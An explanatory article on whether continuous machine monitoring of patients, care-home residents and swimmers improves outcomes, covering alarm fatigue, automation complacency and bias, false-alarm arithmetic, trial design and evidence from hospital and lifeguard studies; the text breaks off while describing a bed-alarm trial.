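# Does constant machine monitoring make vulnerable people safer?

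## What constant monitoring promises, and what must happen after an alert

In machine monitoring, sensors or software continuously observe a person and alert a human carer when something looks wrong. Hospitals use it for patients recovering from surgery and for babies during labour. Care homes use it to detect falls, some psychiatric wards put cameras in bedrooms, and schools run software that scans pupils' writing for signs of suicide risk. Parents can buy a wearable monitor for a healthy baby. "Carer" here means whoever must respond to the alert, such as a nurse, care worker, midwife, parent, lifeguard or school counsellor.

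Some systems only apply fixed thresholds, such as sounding an alarm when any patient's heart rate passes 110 beats a minute. Others use machine learning, in which software learns from records of past events which patterns tend to precede them. These systems may detect subtler signs, but a person still has to come to the patient after an alert.

The outcomes that matter to the person being monitored are death, injury, falls and hospital admission. A machine can detect events accurately without improving these outcomes. For example, a fall detector could register every fall in a care home without changing the number of broken hips.

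### The gaps in the human watch

On a general hospital ward, a nurse typically measures each patient's vital signs, such as heart rate, blood pressure and breathing, every four to eight hours, according to *Impact on Patient Outcomes of Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring on Medical Wards* (2025). *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier studies at the Cleveland Clinic in which surgical patients wore monitors whose readings the staff could not see. In one study, about a fifth of the patients had an oxygen saturation below 90%, which doctors treat as low, for at least ten minutes per hour. The nurses' four-hourly checks missed more than 90% of the episodes in which saturation stayed that low for a full hour. In the other study, the checks missed about half of the episodes of low blood pressure that lasted 15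 minutes or more.

Timing explains much of this, because a check every four hours has a one-in-four chance of landing inside a one-hour episode, however good the nurse is. The monitor in Khanna and colleagues' own trial took a reading every 15 seconds, or about 960 in the four hours between checks.

Death is 140 times as common in the 30 days after surgery as during the operation, according to the *PeriOperative Quality Initiative (POQI) international consensus statement on perioperative arterial pressure management* (2024), yet close observation mostly ends when the patient goes back to the ward. Staff often have time to act before an arrest. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* (2025), the plan for a trial of wearable monitors, cites a finding that 59.4% of patients had at least one abnormal vital sign in the four hours before their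 heart or breathing stopped. The other 40% had none on record, so monitoring vital signs may not give warning of every arrest.

Staff on ordinary wards also have to divide their attention among many patients. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems* (2026) cites a study of 49 unplanned transfers to intensive care that linked 46% of them to insufficient monitoring by nurses, though the sample is small. Even a carer with only one person to watch would struggle, because people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch, an effect called vigilance decrement. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017), a review mainly about pilots, concludes from several experiments that people cannot maintain efficient attention for hours.

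A sensor doesn't get tired and can monitor every bed at once, which makes a strong case for adding one, at least for detection.

### From detection to rescue

Monitoring can rescue someone in danger only if the machine detects the event, an alert reaches another person, that person responds in time, and the response prevents the harm. Hospital researchers use a similar scheme to study deaths from complications that staff might have treated. Burke, Downey and Almoudaris (2022), in *Failure to Rescue Deteriorating Patients*, assessed 52 articles on the problem and sorted the points of failure into "recognize, relay, and react".

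The measure of detection is sensitivity, the share of real events that the machine detects. A machine with 90% sensitivity misses one event in ten. Manufacturers and researchers put most of their effort into detection, which is also the easiest step to measure.

Getting an alert to a person is often difficult. Nakhal, Fawaz and colleagues (2024), in *Critical care nurses and their clinical reasoning for customizing monitor alarms*, surveyed 60 nurses in the critical care units of a Beirut hospital. Forty per cent agreed that staff frequently missed alarms because they could not hear them. The nurses ranked having too few staff to respond second among nine problems with alarms, barely behind frequent false alarms. The sample was small and came from one hospital, but hospitals design critical care units around alarms. A care worker alone on a night shift, at the far end of a corridor, is worse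 placed to hear an alarm and respond. Some systems pass unanswered alerts on to other staff. In the trial by Khanna and colleagues, alerts went to a central station and to the nurse's phone, then to other nurses on the floor if the first did not answer, and then to the unit manager.

Help may not follow even when somebody knows about the danger. Many hospitals have an emergency team that ward staff should call once a patient's vital signs cross set limits. Research cited in *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team* found that staff made no call for 30% to 78% of the patients who met the criteria, and that when they did call, the delay averaged 16 hours. These patients' signs had already crossed the limits, so a better sensor alone would not have brought the team sooner.

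Whether the response prevents harm depends mostly on the kind of event. A nurse who reaches a patient with low oxygen can sit them up, wake them, clear the airway or give oxygen, and the reading may recover in minutes. An alarm that sounds as a frail patient leaves the bed gives the nurse a few seconds to reach them. A fall detector goes off after the fall, when the patient may already have been injured, and a carer can at most shorten the time on the floor. That can be well worth doing, but it does not prevent the fall, so the benefit would not show up in a study that counts falls.

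### How alerts change a carer's behaviour

People adjust to the machine, so it doesn't simply add its detections to those carers would have made without it. Three of these adjustments can lead to deaths.

Alarm fatigue is a slower or absent response to alarms after exposure to many that needed no action. An alarm that doesn't require a carer to do anything is called non-actionable, even if it is technically correct. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (2024) gives the example of a dip in oxygen or a change in heart rate that rights itself within seconds, leaving the nurse who responds with nothing to do. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026) cites figures of over 80% for the share of alarms that are non-actionable in some intensive care units.

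Researchers have not agreed on what else counts as alarm fatigue. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found that many defined the term loosely or not at all. Their working definition includes sensory overload and emotional strain as well as reduced responsiveness. Most of the studies measured alarm fatigue by questionnaire, and only six of the 27 measurement methods involved observing or directly measuring what happened on the ward. Nurses' reports of feeling worn down by alarms are useful, but they are weak evidence of how long patients waited for a response.

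Automation complacency means checking less because a machine is also monitoring, so problems the machine misses go unnoticed. Automation bias means following a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. Suppose a monitor wrongly shows a patient's oxygen as normal. A complacent nurse doesn't visit, because the monitor is quiet. A nurse with automation bias visits and sees that the patient's lips are blue, but believes the monitor. Alarm fatigue is a different failure, in which the monitor correctly sounds an alarm and the nurse doesn't come.

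Authors define automation bias and complacency differently. Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, treat bias as the tendency to defer to the machine and complacency as the failure to check that follows from it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) counts both missed errors and wrongly followed alerts as bias. These definitions matter less than the conditions in which the problems occur. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency appears when people have several tasks competing for their attention, as staff on a hospital ward usually do.

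The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one problem can worsen the other. Reducing false alarms should ease alarm fatigue. But a busy person has little reason to go and look when the machine is nearly always right, and operators tend to trust very reliable systems too much.

### An invented example

Imagine a hospital ward where 100 dangerous events happen in a year. All the numbers here are invented. Without a monitor, staff catch 60 of the events in time. The hospital then installs a monitor that detects 90 of the 100.

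| | Staff alone | Monitor, with good response | Monitor, with alarm fatigue and complacency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events the monitor detects | none | 90 | 90 |
| Alerts that staff act on in time | none | 85.5 (95% of 90) | 45 (50% of 90) |
| Events the monitor misses | not applicable | 10 | 10 |
| Missed events that staff notice themselves | not applicable | 6 (60% of 10) | 2 (20% of 10) |
| Total caught | 60 | 91.5 | 47 |

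In this example, the ward's machine detects 90 of 100 dangerous events. If staff act in time on 95% of the alerts and still notice 60% of the events the machine misses, they catch 91.5, far more than they did without the machine. If alarm fatigue cuts the response to 50% of alerts, and complacency means that staff notice only 20% of the events the machine misses, they catch 47, which is fewer than they did without it.

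Most of the damage comes from the slower response. Complacency about the machine's misses reduces the total by four events, while ignored alerts reduce it by about 40, because the machine misses so few. A better detector barely helps, since raising its sensitivity from 90% to 99% in the bad case lifts the total from 47 to just under 50. Raising the response rate from 50% to 65% with the old detector lifts it to 60.5, about where the ward started.

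One severe assumption in the bad case is that staff notice none of the 45 events whose alerts they ignored. Some nurses would surely come across a few of these on their rounds. If they noticed a fifth, the total would be 56, still short of 60. If they went on noticing 60%, as they did before the machine arrived, the total would be 74 and the monitor would be worth having despite the alarm fatigue. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether carers keep up their own checks after the installation. A hospital can decide to protect those checks, but managers may be tempted to cut them, since fewer rounds is one way a monitor can pay for itself.

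### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Alarm fatigue needs a supply of useless alarms, and simple arithmetic provides one. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that correspond to a real event. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, give the standard formula, in which prevalence is the share of checks where an event is really present:

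Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))]

In another invented case, one check in 1,000 coincides with a real event. The machine detects 95% of real events and raises a false alert on 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. Over 100,000 checks, it detects 95 of the 100 real events and raises 999 false alerts from the other 99,900 checks. The carer therefore gets 1,094 alerts, of which 95, or about 9%, are real.

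This machine is right on 99% of its checks, but 91% of its alerts are false. "99% accurate" is a weak selling point, because a machine that never sounded would be right on 99.9% of checks. Perfect sensitivity would hardly change the share of alerts that are correct, which is 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise that share to nearly half, so the false-positive rate is the number to look at for rare events.

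Constant checking adds to the work of handling false alerts. At one check a minute, a 1% false-positive rate produces about 14 false alerts per person per day. One loose sensor can set off many in a row, so they would not be evenly spread, but someone has to deal with each run.

Romero-Brufau and colleagues describe an 18-year-old college student who gave blood and learned that she had repeatedly tested positive for HIV. The test had a sensitivity of almost 100% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, but only about one in 5,000 women like her had the virus, so her chance of being infected was around 4%. Deterioration in hospital patients is more common, at about two events per 100 patients per day. With 99% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, about two-thirds of alerts would be real. If the false-positive rate rose to 4%, which still looks excellent on paper, only a third would be real.

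The same article shows how a popular summary of accuracy, the C-statistic, can lead a hospital to choose the wrong product. The C-statistic is roughly the chance that a warning score ranks a patient who will deteriorate above one who won't. It doesn't account for how rare deterioration is. The article compares two illustrative scores. The first has a C-statistic of 0.93 and detects 85% of events, while the second has a C-statistic of 0.88 and detects 70%. But the first also produces 16 calls a day per 100 patients, and staff must assess nine patients to find one who is really getting worse. The second produces six calls, and staff must assess three patients to find one. Romero-Brufau and colleagues think the second score is more useful.

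A system with mostly false alerts can still be useful. They point out that a positive predictive value below 50% would be unacceptable in most diagnostic tests, but may be fine for a warning that prompts a brief look at a patient who might otherwise die. They also suggest that a ward can have too few alerts, because staff then forget how to respond. How many false alerts are tolerable depends on how disruptive each one is. Glancing at a patient takes a minute, but waking a frail resident several times a night, or phoning a pupil's parents about an essay, is much more disruptive.

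### Which studies can show an effect on outcomes

Accuracy figures can't show that a monitor saves anyone, because they measure only the first of the four steps. A researcher can calculate sensitivity from old records without any carer responding to an alert. Romero-Brufau and colleagues compare this to HIV testing, where the accuracy of a test is a separate question from whether testing donated blood reduces infections.

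Evidence on patient outcomes is scarce for medical AI. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reviewed every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025. They could link 34 of the 1,357 to registered trials, and three to an evaluation of outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined the FDA's summaries for 691 earlier devices and also found three that reported patient outcomes. Most of these devices read medical scans rather than monitor patients, and counts based on regulatory papers may miss trials that hospitals later ran themselves. Still, a buyer should not assume that an authorised device has evidence on patient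 outcomes.

The cheapest way to look for an effect on outcomes is a before-and-after study. For example, a care home counts falls for a year, installs sensors, and counts again. But other things change too. The home may have hired staff or admitted healthier residents, and if it bought the sensors because of an unusually bad year, the next year would probably have been better anyway. *Before-and-after study* (2020), the UK government's guidance for makers of digital health products, warns that the design cannot rule out other causes. It recommends adding a comparison group that doesn't get the product, which at least shows how much change to expect without it.

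Researchers can also match each monitored patient with a similar patient who had no monitor. This helps, but they can match only on what somebody recorded. If nurses tend to put monitors on the patients who worry them but don't record their concern, the comparison will be biased against the monitor. Randomisation addresses this problem. *Quasi-experimental study*, another page of the government's guidance, explains that assigning people by chance balances even the differences that nobody has identified. It does so only on average, so the groups in a small trial can still differ by chance.

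The natural way to test machine monitoring is usually a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns whole wards or homes, rather than individuals, to an intervention. Alarm fatigue and complacency affect a nurse's work with every patient on the ward. If only half the patients in a bay had monitors, their alarms could draw the nurse away from the other half, which would make the monitors look better than they were. However, in a trial with few wards, researchers can mistake a difference between wards for an effect of the machine.

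One reason to insist on randomised trials is that they sometimes fail to show the benefits reported in other studies. According to *Why don't hospital staff activate the rapid response system (RRS)?*, many studies found fewer cardiac arrests after hospitals introduced emergency teams. The MERIT study, then the only randomised trial across several hospitals, at first showed no benefit. A later analysis of data from both its intervention and control hospitals found fewer arrests and deaths with early intervention. That result is encouraging, but the analysis did not compare the hospitals as they had been randomly assigned.

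Randomised trials can also go wrong. *Surveillance of high-risk early postsurgical patients for real-time detection of complications* (2024) reports a stepped-wedge trial, in which groups switch to the new system in random order until all have it. Covid-19 restrictions stopped the trial at 57% of planned enrolment. New disability three months after surgery was less common with continuous monitoring (39.1% against 43.7%), but all the monitored patients came from one hospital, so the difference may be due to the hospital rather than the monitoring.

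In the trial by Khanna and colleagues, two wards of about 25 beds swapped monitoring methods roughly every four weeks for a year, so each ward served as its own comparison. All the patients wore the same wrist monitor, which used fixed alert thresholds. In one arm, staff could see the readings and received the alerts. In the other, the researchers covered the screens and turned off all but the most extreme alarms. Among the 798 patients analyzed, those with working alerts spent a median of 71 minutes with low oxygen over 48 hours, compared with 104 minutes for the rest. The alerts did not significantly reduce low blood pressure or fast heart rate.

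That is decent evidence that alerts led to something useful, because a monitor cannot raise anyone's oxygen by itself. Khanna and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether half an hour less of low oxygen over two days benefits patients. Four monitored patients died in hospital, compared with seven of the others, and 21 went to intensive care, compared with 31. These differences favour monitoring but could easily be chance, because the trial was too small by a factor of at least ten to settle them. The researchers had also planned to record how nurses responded to the alarms, but the ward's documentation was too poor. Roughly the same share of patients in each arm received oxygen, so the researchers suspect that nurses were repositioning patients or getting them to breathe deeply without recording it. Because the records were poor, the trial also cannot show why patients with working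 alarms still spent over an hour with low oxygen.

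## How well people keep watch, alone and beside a machine

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied attention in laboratories, where they can follow it more closely than Khanna and colleagues could on a busy ward. The first experiments tested people watching alone. Later ones gave people a machine that did most of the monitoring but sometimes made mistakes.

### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that marked German submarines. They were well trained and had obvious reasons to concentrate, but they missed more blips as a patrol went on. The Royal Air Force asked for help, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the task. A pointer moved around a clock face in steps, and volunteers had to report the occasional double step. Detection fell by about 10% in the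 first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two hours, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research written with tank crews in mind.

Many later experiments found the same vigilance decrement in other tasks. At least half of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, and it is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes. Attention therefore drops early in a shift and then levels off. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review from Dalhousie University in Canada, reproduces results from three laboratories. In two of them, the share of signals people detected fell from around 70% to just above 50%. In the third, it fell from about 85% to 75%.

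Those volunteers had about 30 signals an hour to find. People detect a smaller share when signals are rarer, or when they don't know where the next one will appear. A lifeguard may wait years for a drowning, so the laboratory figures probably overstate how well professionals keep watch. People are also better at detecting sounds than sights over a long watch, which favours audible alarms.

Researchers still disagree about what goes wrong. In 1963 one pair of researchers concluded that people become less able to tell a signal from its background, while another pair concluded that people only become more reluctant to report a signal they are unsure of. The Dalhousie review raises a third possibility, that people stop looking for a while. Someone who isn't looking reports no signals and raises no false alarms, and the usual statistics can't easily distinguish that from a mixture of the other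 two explanations. The answer would matter to an employer, because telling people that false alarms are welcome could help those who are reluctant to report but not those who have stopped looking.

### Lifeguards and submerged bodies

Few jobs outside the laboratory are as purely about keeping watch as lifeguarding. In the summer of 2001 Jeff Ellis and Associates, an American aquatic safety firm, tested lifeguards without warning at more than 90 US pools. In each of about 500 tests, a tester sank a mannequin and timed how long the lifeguards took to notice it. They took 1 minute 14 seconds on average. The firm's standard allowed ten seconds, and lifeguards met it in 9% of the tests. They noticed the mannequin within 30 seconds in 43% of tests, and took more than three minutes in 14%.

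Poseidon Technologies, which sold a computer system for detecting drowning, commissioned these tests, and the results appeared in trade magazines. The results therefore deserve some caution, though the method was simple and the shortfall was large.

Part of the delay also comes from the water's surface, which can hide a body from even an attentive lifeguard. Aquatics International's *From the Bottom Up* describes an exercise in which a team filmed mannequins in clear water, without glare or obstructions. Ripples still hid the mannequins, and some of the darker ones disappeared even against a white pool floor. An underwater camera avoids this problem because it films from below the surface.

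Lifeguards can also look straight at a person going under and not notice. *How do lifeguards detect a drowning casualty?* (2021), a summary from the Water Incident Research Hub, describes an experiment that tracked lifeguards' eyes as they watched a swimmer disappear. Among those looking at the right place in the last few seconds, about 40% did not detect the disappearance. The summary also cites a finding that lifeguards on duty detected only about a third of drowning incidents at guarded facilities, with bystanders detecting most of the others. That finding may overstate lifeguards' failures, because a swimmer an arm's length away will often notice trouble first and can help quickly.

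*Beyond certification* (Sharpe, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 lifeguards who had more than 100 months of experience with 16 people who had none. Each person watched two half-hour scenes, one animated and one filmed in a real pool with actors. A bather "drowned" every five minutes, six per scene, and nobody knew how many drownings to expect. The lifeguards detected an average of 4.69 out of six (78%), while the others detected 2.72 (45%). Both groups got worse as the half hour went on, though the lifeguards' performance declined later.

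The participants only had to watch a screen in a quiet room, and they saw more drownings in half an hour than most lifeguards see in years. The experienced professionals among them still missed more than one in five. A real pool has noise, heat and children running on the deck, but other swimmers there may raise the alarm.

Sharpe and colleagues then tested whether training could improve detection, randomly dividing 48 less experienced lifeguards into three groups of 16. One group spent half an hour a week for four weeks looking for drownings in animated scenes, and the trainer replayed any they missed. Another group practised a memory game, and the third did no training. Afterwards, the group trained to spot drownings detected an average of 5.25 out of six, compared with 3.19 for the memory group and 3.50 for the untrained group.

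All three groups watched the same film before and after, but only the first group improved, so familiarity with the film can't explain the gain. The gain may still be partly specific to the test, because the training scenes closely resembled it. Only nine of the trained lifeguards returned two weeks later, and they averaged 5.00. Training improved their detection overall but did not remove the vigilance decrement, since they too detected fewer drownings later in the half hour.

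### Drowning detection systems

Machine monitoring looks well suited to this problem, and pools have been buying it. WIRH's *What is assistive lifeguard technology?* (2022) estimates that more than 150 British pools use a drowning detection system. Some systems use cameras and software that recognises patterns in the images. Others use a device that the swimmer wears. Its signal cuts out underwater, and the system alerts the lifeguard when the swimmer has been under for longer than a fixed threshold. Royal Life Saving Australia's *Advancing Aquatic Safety* (2024) describes AI systems that analyse movement in the pool and alert lifeguards through a smartwatch or an alarm.

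Neither organisation gives figures for rescues or deaths. Royal Life Saving Australia supports the systems as an extra layer of safety and was surveying the industry about how to use them well. WIRH warns that the systems can't identify every swimmer in danger and that, under British guidance, a pool cannot rely on them alone for supervision.

Deaths would be a hard outcome to study because they are rare at guarded pools. *The Influence of Simulated Drowning Audits on Lifeguard Surveillance and Swimmer Risk-Taking* (Schwebel, Jones and colleagues, 2011) cites a United States Lifesaving Association count of 72 deaths at guarded American beaches and pools over five years. The count may well have missed some, but even several times that number across the country would leave most pools with none. A more practical test would repeat the mannequin exercise with the system switched on at randomly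 chosen pools and off at others, and time how quickly a lifeguard reaches the mannequin. This would measure the human response as well as the machine's detection.

The number of lifeguards on duty during the test would also matter. According to WIRH, one reason operators want these systems is that fewer lifeguards could cover the whole pool at lower cost. Adding a system to the existing staff gives a pool a second chance to notice a drowning, but if the pool removes a lifeguard to pay for the system, swimmers may have little more protection than before, especially if the remaining lifeguards look less carefully because the machine is there.

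### Complacency in a flight simulator

Pilots and accident investigators had long talked about "complacency", but until the early 1990s nobody had measured its effects separately from other causes, so it was an open question whether people look less carefully beside a machine. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reported an experiment with 24 adults that measured those effects separately.

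Each person did three jobs at once on a computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to hold the levels steady, and watched four gauges for faults. A program helped only with the gauges. It detected and corrected most faults, but when it missed one, the person had ten seconds to notice and press a key. There were 16 faults every ten minutes.

For one group, the program's reliability stayed constant. Half of these people had a program that always detected 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%), and the other half had one that always detected nine (56%). For the second group, reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. After 40 minutes, the second group was detecting more than 80% of the faults that the program missed. The first group's detection rate stayed low, and the gap between the groups widened over two hours.

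The researchers turned the program off without warning for the last 20 minutes to imitate a total failure. People in the constant group then did better than before, but still did worse than the others.

Within the constant group, complacency did not differ significantly between people whose program detected 14 of the 16 faults and those whose program detected nine, which surprised the researchers. This suggests that frequent misses alone won't keep people alert if the miss rate is steady, although the experiment was small and tested only two levels of reliability. Real monitors may also be far more reliable than either program.

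The researchers had told everyone that the program was not fully reliable and to watch for its misses. They had also told everyone to focus on the other two jobs, which surely encouraged some neglect of the gauges. But both groups had the same instructions and did equally well at the joystick and the fuel tanks, so the constant group was not neglecting the gauges to do better elsewhere.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) is the fuller study, with 40 people over two experiments. The difference between the groups became substantial after about 20 minutes. When the gauges were people's only job, however, they detected the program's misses very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied, so the complacency came from having other things to do. Extra staff on a ward could therefore be a remedy if they give someone time to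 check on patients whose monitors are quiet.

Experience gives only limited protection against relying too much on a machine. In a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals, so a second nurse may not correct the first. *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the patient safety trade magazine PSQH, describes conflicting evidence about clinical experience. People who are confident in their own judgement tend to rely less on the machine, but long familiarity with a machine can lead clinicians to doubt their instincts and accept its errors.

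### What misleading predictions did to nurses' judgement

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, ran a much larger experiment that was closer to nursing than the simulator, which had no patients and a program that gave no opinions. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. To imitate remote monitoring, each participant looked at the records of ten past intensive care patients on a screen and rated their concern about each one on a scale up to ten. Good judgement meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the rest.

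For every patient, the screen showed vital signs, laboratory results and basic details such as age. People judged cases with no help from AI, with an AI estimate of the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, with AI annotations that highlighted the relevant data, or with both.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that, compared with working without AI, people did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

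Performance can be 120% worse because the researchers measured how much more concern people showed for emergency patients than for the others, rather than counting wrong answers. The baseline was this gap among people without AI. In an invented example, people without AI give emergency patients an average concern rating of seven and the other patients three, a gap of four points. A 50% improvement widens the gap to six points. A 100% loss closes it, so people worry equally about both kinds of patient. A 120% loss turns the gap to minus 0.8, so people worry slightly more about the patients who are safe.

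At its worst, then, the AI led the nurses to rate emergencies as less worrying than non-emergencies. The percentages describe judgements, though, and can't be converted into a number of missed emergencies or deaths.

Some of the cases that the algorithm got wrong were ones that people found easy on their own, so each could have covered the other's weaknesses. But people followed the misleading predictions and lost their advantage on those cases, even though the data they would otherwise have used were still on the screen.

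Adding annotations to the predictions did not significantly change the results. Many designers hope that explanations like these will keep wrong predictions from misleading people, because a nurse who sees the software's reasons can notice when they don't support its conclusion. Rayo's explanation is that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "overwhelmed" any effect of the annotations. A nurse can read an answer from a red bar at a glance but has to work one out from highlighted data. On their own, the annotations had a weaker version of the predictions' effect, helping when the AI was right and harming when it was wrong. Highlighting some data also draws attention away from the rest.

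The participants did not reliably recognise when the AI was wrong, though follow-up analyses suggested that they had not reduced their effort or deliberately handed the decision to it.

People in the simulator missed faults because two other jobs competed for their attention, but the nurses and students had one patient in front of them at a time. More staff might therefore reduce complacency but do little about automation bias.

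Such a tool may still do more good than harm overall. A simple average of the reported gains and losses is positive as long as the tool seriously misleads people in fewer than about three cases in ten, and a hospital is unlikely to buy one that does worse. But averaging treats every error alike, and Morey, Rayo and Woods object to it because many small improvements can hide a few disastrous failures. Checking on a patient who turns out to be fine takes a nurse a few minutes, but false reassurance about a patient in danger can be fatal.

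### From the screen to the bedside

Nurses on a ward can use evidence that was not available to the Ohio State participants. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* notes that nurses often recognise subtle signs of deterioration, such as a change in pallor or in a patient's mental state. They can also touch the patient's skin and ask questions. A grey, confused patient is probably harder to ignore than a row of laboratory results, and this is the best reason to expect less automation bias at the bedside, though how much less is a guess. The Ohio State participants also had evidence against the misleading predictions, and they did not use it.

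Nurses can use evidence from the bedside only if they go there, and a low-risk prediction gives them a reason not to. The laboratory results therefore apply most directly when carers decide from a screen which patients to visit. They apply almost unchanged to remote monitoring, where a nurse in another building watches dozens of patients and cannot examine any of them in person.

The study also included only twelve licensed nurses, too few to show much about experienced staff. The researchers allowed for differences in clinical experience, and they write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes, which agrees with the 2010 review. Still, a student in a course exercise may defer to a percentage on a screen more readily than a ward sister who has known the patient for a week.

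The older experiments need different adjustments before they can be applied to a ward. Ward nurses walk about, talk and change tasks rather than staring at a clock face for two hours, so the vigilance decrement describes someone at a bank of monitors better than someone on a round. Nurses also often have more time to notice a problem. The simulator allowed ten seconds to notice a fault, but a patient may deteriorate over hours, and a nurse who misses the first sign can notice the next.

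Keeping watch on a ward is harder in other ways too. In the simulator, people had to find two to seven faults that the program missed every ten minutes, which regularly reminded them that it made mistakes. A good monitor on a ward might miss one event in a month. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency could also limit people's performance when automation that is at least 99% reliable fails completely, but they did not test this.

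### Keeping people alert

Urging people to concentrate had no effect when Mackworth tried it with his volunteers, but interruptions helped. According to the Dalhousie review, a telephone call or a half-hour break could reduce or even remove the decline, and so could telling people how well they were doing. Another experimenter interrupted people for 30 seconds every five minutes and found a much smaller decline. Rotating staff is therefore a sensible policy wherever someone watches continuously, such as at a pool or a bank of monitors. It will do less for ward nurses, whose attention suffers because they have too many tasks.

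Employers can also plant test events, which in theory makes rare signals less rare. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which people trained with frequent signals later did better than people trained with few. Schwebel and colleagues studied the effect of drills at 14 YMCA pools in Birmingham, Alabama. A supervisor arrived unannounced, dropped a dummy into the water and told the lifeguards to rescue it, and managers then posted the results for all the staff. Before the drills, lifeguards were looking at their assigned area in 84% of an observer's checks. This rose to 93% three days afterwards and 95% a month later. Swimmers' risky behaviour also fell, perhaps because they noticed the closer supervision.

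These results are encouraging, but the evidence is weak. Schwebel and colleagues used a before-and-after design without comparison pools, so the lifeguards may have improved over the summer for other reasons. The number of times they scanned the pool each minute did not change. The researchers did not measure whether lifeguards noticed drownings sooner, and the drill did not test this because the supervisor told them about the dummy.

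Planting test events would be awkward in a hospital. A planted alert tests whether anyone responds, but it sends a nurse to a patient who doesn't need one and adds to the useless alarms that cause alarm fatigue. To test for complacency, the hospital would have to plant an event that the machine misses. That means a patient on the ward would have to deteriorate without setting off the monitor, which nobody can arrange outside a simulation.

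The simulator experiment suggests a stranger remedy, deliberately varying the machine's reliability. A program that alternates between detecting 14 and nine faults out of 16 detects 11.5 on average, and if people find 80% of the rest, the total is 15.1. With nobody checking, a program that always detects 14 comes close to that total, and one with 95% sensitivity slightly exceeds it, at 15.2. Making a good monitor worse to keep nurses attentive would therefore cause more events to be missed than the nurses' added attention would catch.

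Recruiters showed a similar pattern in an experiment described by Harvard D3, a Harvard University institute that studies digital business. Those with a visibly flawed AI spent longer on each application and checked its claims, while those with a better one worked faster and delegated more. The researcher, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, recommended designing the system around how people will react to it, not using worse AI.

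A hospital could remove the red bar and keep only the annotations. In the Ohio State experiment, this reduced both the harm from a misleading AI and the benefit from an accurate one. The choice depends on how often the AI misleads and how bad the resulting mistakes are, which a hospital can estimate only from its own patients. The Ohio State team would also like machines to show where their information may not match the patient's actual condition, even when the software has not detected a problem. For example, a display could show that the last blood test is 12 hours old. This principle is from a preliminary list, and the nursing experiment did not test it.

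Morey, Rayo and Woods recommend above all that hospitals test people and AI together before they deploy a tool, using cases where the AI does well, where it struggles and where it fails. They have an interest in saying so, since they invented a method for such tests and are building software for it. But testing the algorithm alone, or the nurses alone, would not have revealed what happened in their experiment. Their method costs more and takes longer than running an algorithm on old records, and it measures judgements rather than what happens to patients.

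## Bed-exit alarms in hospitals and the problem of false alarms

Researchers have tested bed-exit alarms in randomised trials that count falls, whereas the experiments with nurses at screens could only measure judgement. In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) trace the first trial to 1993. It had 70 patients and found no significant benefit, though nurses, patients and families liked the alarm.

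Most bed-exit alarms use a fixed threshold and no machine learning. Staff put a flexible pad with weight sensors under the patient on a bed, chair or toilet, and an alarm sounds when the patient leaves the pad. *Bed alarms in hospitalized patients*, a GeriPal article by the geriatrician Ken Covinsky, explains that the noise calls a nurse and reminds the patient to wait for one.

### Seconds to act

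The pad reacts only when the patient is already getting up. Someone who is weak or dizzy may fall on first putting weight on their legs, so a nurse has to be within a few steps to catch them. Pu and colleagues cite earlier research in which nurses who were not already in the room took an average of 65 seconds to respond. A patient shuffling at half a metre a second could cover about 30 metres in that time.

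A more sensitive pad would give earlier warning but would also sound more often when patients rolled over or reached for a glass. In the same research, 52% of the alarms were false. A short delay before the alarm sounds prevents some false alarms but leaves the nurse less time to respond.

### The Memphis trial

Ronald Shorr of the University of Florida and colleagues (2012) tested the alarms on 16 wards of a Memphis hospital over 18 months. They paired wards with similar fall rates and picked one of each pair at random. On the chosen wards, nurses received training in using the alarms, and support staff promoted them and helped set them up. Staff on the other wards could also use alarms, but nobody encouraged them to. According to Medical Xpress' *Bed alarms not proven to prevent patient falls in hospitals, researchers say* (2012), both groups of wards also used other measures to prevent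 falls.

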